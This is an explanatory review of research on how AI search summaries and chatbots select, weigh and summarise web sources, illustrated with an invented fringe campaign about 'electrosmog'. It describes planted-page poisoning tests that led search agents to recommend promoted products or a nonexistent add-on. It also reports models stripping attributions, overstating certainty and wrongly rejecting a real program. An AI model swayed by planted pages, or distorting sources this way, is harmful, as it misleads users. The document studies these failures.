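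Social media probably accounts for much of the gap on the full page. Xu and colleagues ran further checks on sites that two other rating lists also cover. On those sites, the average for ordinary results rose to about 0.8, and the summaries' lead on PC1 shrank from more than 0.13 to less than 0.01, probably because these lists leave out Facebook and similar sites. One of the lists, which estimates a site's reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference. If social media does explain the gap, Google's summaries have mostly avoided social posts, and they choose among proper news sites about as well as the ordinary results do.

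Aral and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile, because they too used the first page. Their data come from 2024 and 2025, and Google may have improved its selection since. They also searched from 243 countries, whereas Xu and colleagues searched only from the United States. They combined Media Bias/Fact Check's "medium" and "low" classes and called both low credibility, but a "medium" outlet may be a sloppy newspaper, while sources promoting conspiracy theories or pseudoscience belong in the low class. Grossman and colleagues kept the classes apart for their questions about politicians. Medium and low sources together made up 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews and 10.6% of those in ordinary results. The low class alone had more than twice the share in AI Overviews, but both shares were very small, at 0.5% and 0.2%.

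Sports, where fringe sources are of little concern, supplied 51.4% of Xu and colleagues' queries, but the mix of subjects explains less of the result than that share might suggest. The summaries also led by 0.100 on politics and 0.091 on health. The politics and health figures come from only 162 and 74 summaries, so they deserve less confidence than the overall figure.

In the health study, the differences were small. On average, 59% of the cited pages had a credentialed author or reviewer, or an official or academic publisher, compared with 64% of the top five. Agnoli and colleagues trace part of the shift to particular publishers. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the citations, while WebMD and Healthline, which are commercial health publishers rather than fringe sources, gained share. The checklists also measure a page's transparency, not its accuracy.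 Physicians rated summaries very slightly lower when the cited sources did better on the *JAMA* criteria. The Quiet Air Alliance could pass most of these tests by having one of its doctors sign the article, adding references and a date, and disclosing its link to the paint shop.

### What the averages leave out

All the site-based comparisons leave out unrated sites, which are likely to include a disproportionate share of small fringe sites. In Xu and colleagues' data, PC1 ratings cover only 48.6% of the first-page links, compared with 60.4% of the references in the summaries. Aral and colleagues had ratings for about a fifth of the domains on each side of their comparison.

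The missing scores would have to be quite lopsided to overturn Xu and colleagues' result. Let x be the average score of the unrated pages in the summaries and y that of the unrated links on the first page. The full averages are then:

AI Overviews: 0.604 × 0.732 + 0.396x = 0.442 + 0.396x

First page: 0.486 × 0.611 + 0.514y = 0.297 + 0.514y

If x and y are equal, the summaries score higher than the first-page links at any value. If the unrated first-page links are as good as the rated ones (y = 0.611), the summaries score lower only when x is below about 0.43, which is close to Facebook's score. That is possible, but it would require a great many bad pages.

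However, individual summaries can do harm even when the average score looks good. In a summary with the usual eight references, seven sites scoring 0.82 and one scoring 0.10 would average 0.73, almost exactly the mean that Xu and colleagues found. If the site scoring 0.10 supplies the sentence that answers the question, the other seven do little to help the reader. Citing a site that has no rating, which might be true of the Alliance's, does not change the average at all.

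The larger difficulty is that none of these studies was designed to test loaded queries. Trending searches, shopping questions and questions about members of Congress rarely contain a fringe movement's vocabulary. Suppose that one query in a thousand is loaded, about the share that contained conspiracy terms in Robertson and colleagues' sample, and that the sites cited in response have an average credibility score of 0.30 instead of 0.73. The overall mean would fall by only 0.0004, well inside the margin of error. Xu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about the typical summary, but it would be nearly the same whether Google handled "electrosmog" well or terribly. Grossman and colleagues come closest to testing loaded queries, with 1,000 debate questions such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. A third of the AI Overviews on these opened with a yes or a no. But the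 questions use ordinary language, and the paper gives no separate credibility figures for them.

### Overlap with ordinary search

Google says its summaries are based on top web results, but many of the cited pages are not among them. In Xu and colleagues' data, 29.8% of cited domains did not appear anywhere on the first page, and 52% were not in the top ten results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) used different queries in September 2025 and found almost the same share of domains outside the top ten, 53%, with 27% outside the top hundred. In the health study, AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five pages.

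Grossman and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages that two lists share by the number of different pages on both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two identical lists score 1. Two lists of nine pages with three in common score 0.2, because three of the 15 distinct pages appear in both. AI Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18, so they typically shared about three pages. AI Overviews and Google's Gemini chatbot shared even fewer, scoring 0.11.

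Query fan-out, which also fetches pages for other searches, would produce this kind of result. Cited pages that are missing from the first page of results are not necessarily bad. Among references with a score, they averaged 0.757 in Xu and colleagues' data, slightly above the 0.724 for references on the first page, largely because very few were social posts. On a different measure of similarity, ordinary Google and Bing results differ from each other more than Google's results differ from its summaries, and few people object to that. But a fringe page that ordinary search ranks 150th can now reach someone who would never have scrolled that far.

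Studies also disagree on whether summaries favour obscure sites in general. Kirsten and colleagues found that 85% of the sites in AI Overviews were among the million most visited, against 89% of those in ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found a larger difference in the first source listed, which came from one of the thousand most popular sites 52.7% of the time in ordinary results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Aral and colleagues report the opposite, with AI search linking more to the top thousand sites and less to the long tail. They used a different popularity list, which ranks domains by how often devices look up their addresses. But 23.3% of the domains in their AI results were missing from that list, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results, so even their data give only mixed support for the idea that AI search avoids obscure sites.

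Popularity is a poor guide to reliability. Facebook is one of the most popular sites, while a learned society for radiation research may have fewer visitors than the Quiet Air Alliance. Summaries that depend less on popular sites can cite either the society or the Alliance, depending on the query.

The cited pages also vary from day to day. When the same trending query produced a summary on two different days, the set of cited pages was identical in only 0.24% of Xu and colleagues' comparisons. Changing news explains some of this, but Kirsten and colleagues found a similar pattern with less topical queries. AI Overviews generated two months apart shared 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for ordinary results. The answer itself can change within minutes. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, an AI Overview changed its answer from no to yes in five minutes.

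Trivial changes in wording also affect the results. Grossman and colleagues changed "what is" to "what's", spelled out abbreviations, and added or removed question marks. They compared the resulting lists with rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top. Repeating an identical query gave 0.69 for AI Overviews and 0.86 for ordinary results. The small edits lowered these scores to 0.49 and 0.74. Grossman and colleagues suggest that the light model behind AI Overviews may depend more on keywords than on what the user means. If so, replacing "radiofrequency exposure" with "electrosmog" should change the sources much more than adding an apostrophe does. Because the results are unstable, a screenshot of a summary citing a fringe page proves only that it happened once, and Google has not necessarily fixed the problem if the page is gone the next morning.

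### Pages written by AI

Some of the pages that AI search cites were written by a language model. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 cited pages and ran the 19,154 whose text they could read through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It flagged about 16% of those pages. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

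This detector seems more likely to have missed AI-written text than to have mislabeled human writing, though the bad reputation of such detectors is partly deserved. It flagged none of 200 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, the true share of AI-written pages would be closer to 23%, although some of the 105 articles may have had human authors.

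Allaham and Diakopoulos did not run the same questions through ordinary search, so their data can't show whether chatbots cite more AI-written pages than a list of links would. They also did not study AI Overviews. A machine-written page can still be accurate. The detector flagged pages on the US government's archive of medical papers and on a United Nations climate site, where a researcher may have used a model to polish the English. It also flagged 28 pages from Factually, a site that says "Accuracy is hard" on its homepage and calls itself an AI-powered research tool.

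AI-written pages matter here mainly because they are quick and easy to produce. Almost all of the flagged pages (97.1%) came from outside the 25 most cited domains, many of them from small sites on a single health or environmental subject. Filling a data void used to take a group of committed people some weeks, but one person with a language model can now publish a page for every variation of "electrosmog and sleep" in an afternoon. A search system that draws on less popular sites then has more chances to retrieve one.

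### Which sites block AI crawlers

While cheaply made pages multiply, the publishers of some of the best ones are blocking AI crawlers. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list which automated crawlers may use the site, and well-behaved companies obey it. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), cited by Allaham and Diakopoulos.

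At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited in Xu and colleagues' data carried advertising, which earns nothing if the reader stops at the summary. A campaign group, by contrast, wants people to believe that electrosmog harms children, and a summary that repeats the claim serves that aim whether or not anyone clicks.

Grossman and colleagues identified 21 major publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times and *Nature*, that ordinary search and AI Overviews had each used for at least 20 queries but that Gemini never cited. All 21 block Google-Extended, the robots.txt setting that keeps a site's content out of Gemini's training and its cited answers. Google says the setting has no effect on search rankings or on AI Overviews. Yet AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less than ordinary search did, even after Grossman and colleagues allowed for a site's popularity and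 subject. They call this surprising and do not explain it. Paywalls might be part of the reason, since many of the same publishers have them.

Blocking harms an answer more when there were fewer reliable pages to begin with. Suppose that, in the invented counts of pages on household radio waves, half of the reliable sites block the crawler and none of the fringe sites do. Among pages containing the specialists' term, "radiofrequency exposure", the count goes from 600 reliable and 15 fringe to 300 and 15. The reliable share slips from 98% to 95%, which a reader would hardly notice. Among pages containing the campaigners' term, "electrosmog", the count goes from 20 reliable and 80 fringe to 10 and 80, and the reliable share falls from 20% to 11%.

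The effects of blocking will vary by subject, because the blockers on Grossman and colleagues' list are mostly news organisations and scientific publishers. Public health agencies want people to read their advice and have little reason to block crawlers. That helps with questions an agency has already answered, but less with a new rumour that only reporters have investigated, or a disputed study whose rebuttal is in a journal that Gemini is not allowed to cite. On the questions about politicians, 15.0% of Gemini's rated sources were classed as medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews, which can still draw on the blocked sites. Gemini also relied more on Fandom, a host for fan-written encyclopedias, and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Blocking could explain these differences, because a chatbot that cannot cite Reuters has to use other sources, but the two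 systems also differ in other ways.

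## How a language model chooses between conflicting pages

The pages the system retrieves may disagree. For the parent's question, the model might receive the Quiet Air Alliance's claim that electrosmog lowers melatonin and a health agency's statement that studies have found no effect of household radio waves on sleep. It can follow the Alliance, follow the agency or report both. Researchers study this choice by giving models conflicting documents and changing one thing at a time, such as the wording, the name of the source or the number of documents that agree.

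### Relevance and style

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) report an early test in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers turned each question into two opposing statements, searched Google for both, and took from each page the passage of a few hundred words that best matched the question. Two language models labelled each passage as a yes or a no, and the researchers dropped it if the labels differed. The dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages in the version for Llama 2, one of the five models they tested.

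Each model received a question, one yes passage and one no passage, with an instruction to rely only on those passages. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gives the passage's answer. For a yes passage p and a question q:

WR(p, q) = average over all no passages p′ of 1[f(p, p′, q) = yes]

Here f is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Pairing a yes passage with five no passages, in both orders, gives ten contests. If the model answers yes in seven of them, the passage's win rate is 0.7.

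Wan and colleagues then edited the passages and measured the win rates again. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. But adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Among the unedited passages, those more similar to the question also had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4, while readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. By this evidence, the Alliance would gain more from putting the parent's question in its first line than from adding a bibliography.

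A language model made the edits and may have invented any references it added, so a system that gave those references no weight was not obviously making a mistake. The models also saw no web address, publication date or page heading. The study therefore tests style and is weak evidence about whether models take into account who published a page. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites it as evidence that models largely ignore a document's source, but the models in the study were never shown the publisher's name.

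### Preferences between named sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models choose between conflicting facts when they are shown the source of each. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from four families. To keep the models from relying on memory, they invented the people, buildings and products, as well as the sources credited with the facts. They built 7,440 pairs of tables, with each pair describing the same thing but differing in one detail. One pair gives a woman called Sarah Kim two birth dates, 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987, and the model must choose between them by answering A or B.

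The model answers once without sources and once with them. The second time, table A might come from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and table B from a social media account. The source preference, SP, is the change in the model's answer:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, divided by its total for A and B. Suppose that without sources a model gives 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, and the rest to stray outputs. Then P(A) is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. That is above one half, but perhaps only because table A came first, since many models favour a position. With sources, the model gives 0.63 to A and 0.27 to B, so P(A) is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. The preference for the registry is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, or 10 points. The researchers also run each pair in the opposite order. If the probability of the registry's date then rises from 0.40 to 0.54,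 a gain of 14 points, the average preference is 12 points. (These probabilities are invented.)

Every model favoured a claim with a named source over one marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above the other two types. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for newspapers with a larger circulation disappeared when Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models were not simply favouring larger numbers.

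None of these sources exists, so the models could rely only on the type of name and the stated popularity. Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account for a birth date is a sensible default, but the same default would presumably help a fringe group that called itself an institute.

Real outlets have reputations too. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about the news of 2024, each with an article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet on the same event. They counted the citations to each side, L and R, and calculated a Citation Preference Index:

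CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

The index ranged from 4.97% to 10.64%, always in favour of left-leaning outlets. At 10.64%, about 55 of every 100 citations go to those outlets. Removing the outlets' names shrank the preference considerably, and swapping the names between the articles almost reversed it. Traditional retrieval methods, which rank documents by how well they match a query, showed a much smaller preference or none on the same articles.

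Dai and colleagues call this political bias. They checked that the paired articles were equally relevant but did not match the outlets for reliability, so some of the effect could be a preference for outlets with a better reputation for accuracy. Either way, the outlet's name mattered more than the article's text. GPT-4o identified an outlet's political leaning 99.84% of the time from its name, but only 63.63% of the time from the article alone, which is not far above chance.

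*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in 12 models, most strongly in the larger ones. In one experiment, each model had to choose one article from the left, centre or right on each of 3,855 news events. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. When the researchers put the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets on right-leaning articles, the models chose those articles more often.

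Some preferences varied sensibly with the subject. Asked to choose between research papers with equivalent content, models picked the one labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. But such preferences depend on the model recognising the source's name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, and in 53% when it saw only the account name "@apfactcheck". Models also tend to treat similar-looking names alike, so Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could choose a name close to a respected one.

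### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues next set a government source against social media accounts that made the same claim more than once. They compared the source preference in each case with the preference when each side made its claim once.

| What the model saw against one government table | Average change in SP (points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---:|---|
| Two tables from two accounts | 33.90 | Social media |
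| The same table twice from one account | 30.04 | Social media |
| One table naming two accounts | 6.17 | Government |

The effect depended mostly on how often the text appeared, rather than on how many accounts supported the claim. If the models had been counting accounts, two accounts would have had the same effect whether they shared a table or had one each, and one account repeating itself would have added nothing. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, originally preferred government sources over social media by only 3.4 points. Repetition shifted that preference by 33.2 points, so the model then favored the anonymous account by about 30 points.

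In the experiment, one social media account and a duplicate were enough to outweigh the registry. A simple calculation shows how far this is from a reasonable weighting. Suppose that the registry is right 90% of the time and a social media account 60% of the time, that only two birth dates are possible, and that both are equally likely at the start. The registry alone makes the odds on its date 9 to 1. One account giving the other date divides those odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, leaving 6 to 1. A second, independent account reduces them to 4 to 1, but if the first account posts again, the odds should stay at 6 to 1. Outweighing the registry would take six independent accounts, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6, which is less than 9, and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4.

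Fringe pages often copy one another. If five sites republish the Alliance's article, the parent's results may contain six pages that agree, although only one author made the claim. Each copy has its own address and site name, so the copies resemble the two accounts with separate tables, which had the largest effect. Bulk publishers can produce such copies deliberately. A search engine that filtered out exact duplicates would remove some copies but miss lightly reworded ones.

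Rewording may not weaken the effect much. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models up to ten documents that contradicted their original answers. With only one or two documents, distinct evidence was needed to start changing the answers. With more, paraphrases of one argument could change answers more readily than the same number of distinct documents. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) kept the content fixed and changed only how the system divided it into records. This also changed how much influence the evidence had. The way a system divides retrieved text can therefore affect an answer even when the pages and their sources stay the same.

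Repetition matters less when the documents agree. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* describes an experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a retrieved document left the overall accuracy of the answers unchanged. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repetition acted as a tiebreaker between contradictory claims. A dispute between fringe pages and specialists is much closer to the conflict in Schuster's experiment.

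### Judging reliability and using the judgment

Telling a model to consider its sources helps somewhat, but retraining it works better. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify who supported each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but consistently restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model. Instructions to be impartial did worse. When Dai and colleagues asked models to keep their citations unbiased, the political lean grew in nearly all cases. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet, with little effect.

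A model's assessment of a source may have little to do with how it uses that source. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate passages for convincingness on a five-point scale, and the ratings barely matched the win rates. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the answers showed the same preference the models had shown in practice, but more strongly. In 38, they showed the opposite preference.

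In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with real news sites. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told the model that a named outlet had given a certain figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. A model that weighed its sources well would change its answer more for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one.

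The models hardly favored more reliable outlets. When two outlets gave the same figure for the same question, the more reliable one had the larger effect only 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The correlation between an outlet's reliability, as measured by its PC1 score, and the size of its effect was 0.03. The correlation for popularity was 0.07, about twice as large but still tiny. Two of the models gave similar results when the prompt presented the claim as retrieved from the web.

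Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the clear ranking in Schuster and colleagues' study. Names are enough to distinguish a civil registry from an anonymous account, but distinguishing a careful newspaper from a careless one requires some knowledge of both. Schuster and colleagues also put two claims side by side, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues set one claim against the model's own first answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests models' media literacy by giving them a web address with each document, also found that recent models performed poorly.

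Asking the models to rate an outlet's reliability before answering helped somewhat. Their ratings correlated with the PC1 scores at 0.41, so the models knew a fair amount about the outlets. The changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, but with the PC1 scores at only 0.089. The models misjudged some outlets and then only partly acted on their judgments.

Newer and larger models were no better at favouring reliable outlets, but they were better at recognising wrong figures. When its first answer was correct, GPT-5 kept it 92% of the time after being shown a false claim, compared with 53% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This protects people who ask about subjects the model already answers accurately, but it helps less with new or obscure subjects, where data voids also tend to occur.

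### Newer models with search results

Of these studies, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conditions closest to a working search system. The researchers gave 13 recent models a search tool and 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The tool returned saved Google results in which the researchers had replaced one or three of the top ten with invented pages promoting a product or service. The models could search again and answer in their own words. The researchers counted how often the answers recommended that product or service.

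The models differed widely in how often they made the promoted recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of tests, and Gemini-3-Flash did in 31.4%. Across all 13 models, a single official-looking page succeeded 14.2% of the time on average, three pages that appeared to agree independently 24.8%, and three that cited one another 37.2%. Telling models to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered Gemini-3-Flash's rate only to 24.6%, but cut another model's from 17.4% to 6.1%.

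Chen and colleagues' results on repetition partly contradict those of Schuster and colleagues. As the number of distinct, agreeing pages rose from one to two to three, Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose from 39% to 55% to 77%. Repeating one official-looking source up to three times made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model, but it suggests that the 30-point effect of an account repeating itself may not carry over to newer search systems, although the effect of apparent agreement seems to. Several fringe sites carrying the same article fall between the two cases, because separate sites are publishing identical text.

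Some of the other older findings carry over better than others. Models preferred official-looking sources both in the forced-choice tests and in Chen and colleagues' free-form answers. When Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third option, "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order. Wan and colleagues' result on references and tone is less certain, because it rests on models from 2023, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, already departed from the pattern on relevance. All the forced-choice tests probably exaggerate how completely models favor one page, since a real summary can describe a disagreement. Schuster and colleagues also designed their pairs so that both answers were equally plausible, whereas the Alliance's claim about melatonin contradicts research that a model has probably been trained on.

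Tests of commercial chatbots are closer to what the parent would see, but they make it hard to separate the model's choice between pages from the earlier steps. According to a memo by the foreign-policy think tank FDD (2026), Claude searches with Brave, while Gemini uses Google's own index. If a chatbot cites a state-run outlet instead of a major newspaper, the model may have preferred that outlet, or the newspaper may have blocked the chatbot's crawler.

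Even a model that resists planted pages on familiar subjects can be misled by them on an unfamiliar one. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for AI agents and planted three pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never been misled by planted pages in the main test, accepted the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it, but in 8 of 10 tests with no planted pages, the model also rejected OpenClaw, a real agent program, or its add-ons.

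## How summarising removes signs of a source's credibility

A model can judge a source only by what the system passes on to it, and a reader of the answer can judge it only by what the model then writes. Suppose that the Quiet Air Alliance's article contains these two paragraphs:

> We are parents fighting the telecoms industry, NOT scientists. Last winter 14 of our families switched off their routers at night and kept sleep diaries, and nine of them reported better sleep. We believe that electrosmog disturbs children's sleep by lowering melatonin. Official bodies say there is no proof, but they have never looked properly. Members get a discount on shielding paint.

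A careful reader can be wary of this source without knowing any physics. The writers say that they are not scientists, that their evidence is 14 diaries, that official bodies disagree with them and that they have a connection with a paint seller. The parent's summary omits all four disclosures.

### From the page to a sentence

Software removes the first signs of a source's credibility when it extracts the text. It discards the layout, the site's name at the top of the page and probably the paint banner, which hints that somebody may profit from the warning.

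The system then cuts the text into passages. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of search systems, used overlapping blocks of about 100 words, though commercial systems may use other sizes. If a cut falls between the Alliance's two paragraphs, the system will probably keep the second, which contains nearly every important word in the parent's question. The model then receives a claim about melatonin with no sign that its authors lack expertise or that it rests on 14 sleep diaries.

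For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source it cited, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Leaving out the 29 makes the share of events intensified by climate change look like 11% instead of 86%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the system cut this detail before the text reached the model or the model left it out.

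The model then rewrites "We believe that electrosmog disturbs children's sleep by lowering melatonin" as "Electrosmog can disturb children's sleep by lowering melatonin." The reader no longer learns that this is a belief, or whose belief it is. The added "can" means that the harm doesn't always occur, not that anyone doubts it occurs at all, so the sentence sounds more cautious than it is. The summary also omits the Alliance's admission that official bodies disagree.

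The journalists in the EBU and BBC study looked for this kind of dropped attribution. Asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership gives "the best security guarantees in modern history", an opinion a Czech politician had given in an interview. It also presented the White House's account of how President Trump calculated his tariffs as settled, although several economists had refuted it. Assistants also misattributed opinions. Gemini credited a Belgian broadcaster with the view that there would have been no AI revolution without Nvidia, when the broadcaster had quoted a financial economist.

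Such problems were significant in 6% of the answers, ranging from 1% to 17% across the participating organisations. The broadcasters had asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, and public broadcasters label opinions carefully. The fairly low rate therefore suggests that chatbots usually keep opinion and fact apart when their sources do. Campaign groups often state their opinions as facts, without an "according to" that the model could keep.

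The model also has to join the Alliance's claim to material from other pages. The parent's summary continues, "Keeping a regular bedtime also helps." The advice comes from the health agency, but the model added the word "also". This makes a regular bedtime look like a second remedy for electrosmog, and so makes the agency seem to accept the Alliance's claim. In a list of links, the contrast between the Alliance and the agency next to it was a credibility cue, and merging them removes it. The Swedish broadcaster SVT described one Gemini answer in the EBU and BBC study as a "mishmash" of facts, opinions and analysis that an average reader could hardly untangle. In an otherwise factual answer for Radio France, Perplexity asserted that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions, without indicating that this came from a satirical column.

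In the finished summary, the Alliance appears only as a small link. SVT complained that none of the four chatbots put sources "front and centre". Lack of room may be part of the reason. "According to the Quiet Air Alliance, a campaign group that sells shielding paint" would restore most of the missing cues in 13 words. But the AI Overviews in Huang and colleagues' study averaged 83 words and seven references, and introducing all seven sources at that length would take 91 words. A system could still introduce just the one source that needs it, if it could identify that source.

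Without an attribution, the sentence reads as Google's own statement. Google has argued that it warns users about possible errors and that they can check the answers themselves. A Munich court nevertheless held the company liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group on automated decision-making.

### Tentative and certain language

Huang and colleagues also measured how cautious the answers sounded. They collected answers to 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, from GPT-4o-mini without web search, from the same model with web search, and from AI Overviews where Google showed one. They then used a word-counting program to calculate the share of tentative words in each answer, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and the share of words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "never".

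| | GPT without search | GPT with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tentative words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certain words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Ratio of certain to tentative | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Tentative language was 40% less common in GPT with search, and 60% less common in AI Overviews, than in GPT without search. An average answer from GPT without search contained about two tentative words, and an average AI Overview contained fewer than one. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but by a smaller proportion, so the balance shifted towards certainty. Huang and colleagues' claim that search removes hedging while "preserving" confidence is therefore too strong.

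These figures compare summaries with a model answering from memory, not with the cited pages, so they do not show that summaries strip hedges from their sources. A model that has looked up a date has good reason to drop the "perhaps" it would otherwise have used. The 60% figure also mixes the effect of search with differences between two companies' models, since AI Overviews run on Gemini. The comparison between the two versions of GPT isolates the effect of search better. The effect also varies by subject. In technology, AI Overviews hedged far less than GPT with search, while in history, education and business the two hedged about equally.

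Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared texts directly with their rewritten versions. They gave five models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each one, and also rewrote the findings as newspaper copy and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is:

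δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

Because c can't be measured directly from a text, the researchers had another model judge which text in each pair sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original. They counted the pairs in which δ was not zero. The judge's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the judge was at least as good as one person. Both correlations also reflect how much people disagree about certainty.

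The paraphrases of scientific findings changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64.0% of cases, depending on the model, and the newspaper versions did so in 44.3% to 75.3%. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. In the newspaper versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model tended to adopt the phrases of science journalism, such as "Researchers have" and "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept "We find". Replacing "we" with "researchers" also changes the apparent speaker, and can make a claim by particular people with something to prove sound like the view of a profession.

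Human journalists also change how certain findings sound, but apparently less often than the models. Their news versions of the findings did so in 23.9% of cases, though they were writing for real publications and not following the instructions given to the models.

When the models summarised 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what a search system does, 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims changed in certainty. Increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases, but these ratios are less reliable because Belem and colleagues had not checked this version of their measure against human ratings. Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Search systems that condense each page and then write an answer from the condensed versions rewrite the text twice. With scientific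 findings, however, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite.

A text can also keep its hedges and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes:

- a finding about particular people or a stated share of them becoming a claim about a whole category
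- the past tense becoming the present
- a description becoming a recommendation

One abstract reported that a procedure for severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Many of the claims broadened in summaries still contained words such as "may" and "suggests".

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, but the gap might have been smaller if press officers had written the human ones. *Summarization Is Not Dead Yet*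 (2026), which draws on newer evidence, also reports that human summaries remain more faithful and informative than those by models.

The two studies disagree about remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation, while setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero cut those odds by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness increased changes in certainty, mostly upwards. Their most explicit prompt, which told models to preserve certainty, balanced the increases and decreases, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty. The first study concerns scope and the second certainty, and a setting that protects one may not protect the other.

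None of these texts came from a fringe source, and fringe writers often hedge very little. The only hedge a summary could remove from the Alliance's passage is "We believe". A health agency is more cautious. It might write that studies "have not found consistent evidence" of an effect, which a model might turn into "there is no effect". That change would work against the Alliance. But when models make every source sound more certain, readers can no longer distinguish a group that is always certain from one that words its claims carefully.

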